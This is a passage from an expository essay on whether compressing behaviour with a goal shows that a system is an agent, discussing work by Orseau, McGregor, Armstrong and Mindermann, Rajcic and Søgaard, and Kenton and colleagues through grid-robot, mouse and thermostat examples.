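| Two perpendicular directions | 22 | 220 |
| One goal | 27.5 plus the planner | About 185 plus the planner |

For ten paths, the goal description is shorter than the mechanical one if the planner takes fewer than 35 bits. A planner can be that short only if the language already has a short way to express "shortest path". With more paths, the planner could be longer and the goal description would still be shorter overall, because the planner is counted only once.

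But a mechanical description can be shorter than 220 bits. Only four cells are exactly ten across and ten up or down from the goal, so the ten paths must share four starting points. We can list the pair of directions for each starting point once, which takes eight bits, and note that every path has ten moves in each of its two directions. This reduces the total to about 183 bits, plus the bits needed to state these regularities. That is roughly as long as the description that uses the goal, even if we don't count the bits needed to describe the planner.

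The goal is a much shorter description when the robot starts from ten unrelated cells. A list of directions and distances must then cover each start separately, which amounts to naming the last cell of every path and takes about 100 bits. Naming the goal takes ten bits, however many paths there are. The saving of about 90 bits measures something we would naturally call aiming at a cell, since the robot ends up in the same place wherever it starts.

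A defender of the mechanical description can still say that the robot follows the rule "make any move that brings you closer to this cell". This rule takes about as many bits to state as the goal and predicts the same paths. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, a thermostat, which switches on the heating when the room is too cold and can equally well be described as trying to keep the room at the right temperature. On an empty grid, the two kinds of description can be the same rule in different words. If there were walls, a robot that always moved closer could get stuck behind one, so the mechanical rule would have to include a way to find a route.

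A mechanical description can include a planner and a goal, because a universal language can express any computable rule. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device therefore needs at most a fixed number of extra bits, which encode a program that turns goals into actions. With an ideal measure of description length, a description that uses a goal can't be shorter than a mechanical one by more than this amount, however long we watch.

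One proposal is to penalize slow programs, so that a description of something as a device has to count the computing time its planner uses. A description of it as an agent still wouldn't count planning time, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, the proposal would also penalize goals more heavily, for example by counting the length of each goal's description twice. This may work well in practice, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and a close result may depend on that choice.

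### Goals that fit anything

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that finding a goal that fits a system means little. In their framework, an observer credits the system with a goal and with beliefs about its surroundings. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would make the system more likely to achieve that goal in the surroundings it supposedly believes it is in. Those surroundings need not resemble the real ones.

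They prove that for any system whose behaviour involves no chance, an observer can find an attribution under which its actual behaviour is the only best one. The observer can do this by crediting the system with the belief that success becomes impossible as soon as it departs from that behaviour. A rock on a hillside, for example, would count as succeeding perfectly at lying still. The theorem doesn't extend to systems that act partly at random, because a random mixture of behaviours can be best only if each behaviour in it is equally good, in which case the mixture isn't the only best one.

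McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to methods like the one in *Agents and Devices*. Behaving optimally for some goal is not special, so it doesn't show that a system is an agent.

Counting bits deals with much of this problem. To state the goal of making exactly the robot's 20 moves, we have to list the moves, which takes 40 bits even before we add a planner. In general, a short program can turn such a goal back into the behaviour, so the goal can't be much shorter than the best mechanical description. The two can be nearly the same length when the mechanism is simple, as with the purpose of doing whatever rule 30 does, so an investigator shouldn't treat a saving of a few bits as a discovery.

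McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't yet say which attributions are better than others. They suspect the answer involves limits on what a system can remember or compute. This seems plausible, since a goal is most useful for prediction when it is simpler than the list of actions it leads to.

### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

Even a goal that saves many bits may be the wrong one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether knowing what a person would do in every situation is enough to work out what the person wants. They represent the person by a reward function $R$, which scores actions, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. If the observed behaviour is $\pi$, any pair with $p(R) = \pi$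 fits the evidence perfectly.

Three such pairs for the robot on the grid are:

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best moves for its goal | Reach the cell |
| Chooses the worst moves for its goal | Stay away from the cell |
| Follows a fixed rule and ignores its goal | None |

All three predict the same paths. Reversing both the planner and the goal turns the first pair into the second and takes only a few extra bits in any ordinary language. The difference in length is therefore too small for us to tell whether the robot is good at reaching the cell or hopeless at avoiding it.

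Armstrong and Mindermann also show that pairs like the third are always among the shortest. A short program can take the shortest pair that fits the behaviour, run its planner on its goal to produce that behaviour, and then wrap the result in a new planner that does the same thing whatever its goal. The new pair is longer only by the length of that program. This holds in what they call a reasonable language, one in which such operations are short. The condition excludes languages designed to favour one answer.

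Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem is worse for people, because an accurate description of someone's goals and biases is probably much longer than one of these empty alternatives. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the strength of this effect for chocolate and for wine, and do the same for every other bias. An account with no goal has no biases to describe. The argument that realistic accounts are longer is mostly qualitative, and they label its conclusion a conjecture, but the result about reversed goals doesn't depend on it.

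*Agents and Devices* avoids most of this by allowing only one kind of planner, which computes the best move and takes it with some probability. But that probability can be anything from zero to one. Suppose the triangle always avoided the best move towards the blue balloon and chose equally among the other three. Each move would take about 1.6 bits to encode instead of two, so over a long record the goal of reaching the blue balloon would help compress the behaviour of a triangle that was avoiding it.

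Most people would rule out such cases by assuming that things are usually reasonably good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this sort of assumption normative, because it sets what counts as approximately rational, and they argue that nobody can derive it from observed behaviour alone. The assumption hardly matters for predicting the robot, since the reversed goal yields exactly the same predictions, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the robot and has to decide whether to carry it to the cell or keep it away.

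### Is goal-directedness only in the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It mainly criticises a 2024 proposal by MacDermott and colleagues, which measures how well we can predict a system's decisions if we assume it is optimising a goal. The standard example is a mouse in a maze that may or may not be looking for cheese.

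Some of their objections involve goals that the mouse can't affect. If the maze contains no cheese, or if every route leads to the same result, walking at random is as good as any other strategy. They allow that a more careful definition could deal with many of these cases, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure already gives a score of zero to a goal that a system can't influence. Comparing description lengths also handles these cases fairly well, because a goal that makes every move equally good doesn't help predict which move the mouse will make.

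It is harder to decide exactly which goal the mouse has. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry. Adding another detail to a goal often makes no difference to what we observe. If two goals predict the recorded behaviour equally well, the repaired test selects the one with the shorter description, but which is shorter can depend on whether the language has a word for cheese. Experiments can help. An investigator could replace the cheese with bread, and a mouse that wanted only cheese would probably lose interest. But some distinctions will always remain untested.

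Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. With enough examples, the classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers see this as a sign that networks can achieve the same goal in too many ways for the weights to reveal it. This is weak evidence about systems in general because it covers one artificial set-up, and they acknowledge that the failure may be due to the classifiers.

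Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that a measurement of goal-directedness reflects how well a system fits a particular way of modelling it. This seems right, but it doesn't make the measurement arbitrary. Once an investigator has fixed a list of goals, a planner and a language, the number of bits that a goal saves no longer depends on anyone's opinion. They don't object to using such measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions and apply the measures only where appropriate.

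### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose testing whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects, instead of counting bits. Their reasons include two problems with the method in *Agents and Devices*. The first is that a system with only one choice between two options has nothing to compress, since describing the choice already takes only one bit. The second is that a thing may suit a goal by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

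They illustrate the test with a mouse standing between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four, and slips the other way the rest of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

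If the mouse tries to go left, the chance is 0.3. Suppose the experimenters then usually put the cheese on the left instead, and give the mouse enough trials to find out. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also change direction if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it tries for. A mouse that likes turning right will keep trying to turn right in both cases.

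Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for working out from such experiments which variables are a system's decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. The investigator doesn't have to guess the objective in advance, but someone still has to choose the variables and be able to change how they affect one another.

This test and the compression test can disagree. A network that has finished training on Go may be easy to describe as trying to win, but its weights no longer change. If someone changed the rules so that the player who would normally win now lost, the network would probably keep playing as before. Kenton and colleagues would generally not count the network alone as an agent, but they would count it together with its training process, because training under the new rules would have produced a different network. They treat the thermostat the same way. If the heater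 started to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so it counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

Whether to include that process therefore depends on which kind of purpose the investigator wants to find. Someone looking for a designed purpose would include the designers, while someone looking for something nearer to a goal of the device's own would exclude them. Rosenblueth and his colleagues' torpedo shows how strict the search becomes when the designers are excluded. If someone reversed the connection to its rudder, it would steer away from its target and never correct the mistake.

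The adaptation test deals with the rock better than compression does, because it depends on what would happen in circumstances that never arose. But it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a mouse that adapts perfectly could still, in principle, hate cheese and be consistently wrong about how to avoid it. Nor can anyone use the test on a Roman dodecahedron, since the object has no behavior that could adapt and its makers are dead.

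### The list of goals and their prices

Searching over purposes removes the most serious form of circularity. *Agents and Devices* used the same four goals for every record, and the mechanical description did better than those goals when the triangle ran in circles. The test could not have given that result if it had assumed that the triangle had a purpose.

The investigator still has to choose which goals to allow. If the list contains only four balloons, the test can't show that the triangle's goal involves walls. Listing every goal that a computer program could express would avoid this, but it would also include goals that fit any behavior. The investigator would then have to rule those out by the number of bits needed to describe each goal, which depends on the language used.

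The original code used ten bits to name each cell on the grid. Suppose an investigator expects the robot to head for one of three landmarks, and chooses a code that names each landmark in two bits and every other cell in 12. If the planner's length isn't counted, as it wasn't in the balloon experiments, describing a single path to a landmark by its goal now takes 19.5 bits, compared with 22 for the mechanical description. With the original code, it took 27.5. The investigator's expectations therefore changed which description is shorter, even though the robot behaved the same way.

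This effect is limited because no language can give short names to more than a few of the goals. The description also has to name the goal only once, however many paths it covers. If the starting points are unrelated, each new path adds about ten bits to the goal description's advantage, so one extra path makes up for the difference between a two-bit name and a 12-bit one.

The language therefore works like a starting opinion, which enough evidence can overcome when the rival descriptions make different predictions. When they make the same predictions, as the reversed goals do, more evidence of the same kind never helps, and the choice between them depends on the language. The language also has a large influence when there is little evidence. There may be little evidence even about the Roman dodecahedra, because copies of a single design are more like one path seen a hundred times than a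 hundred paths from different places.
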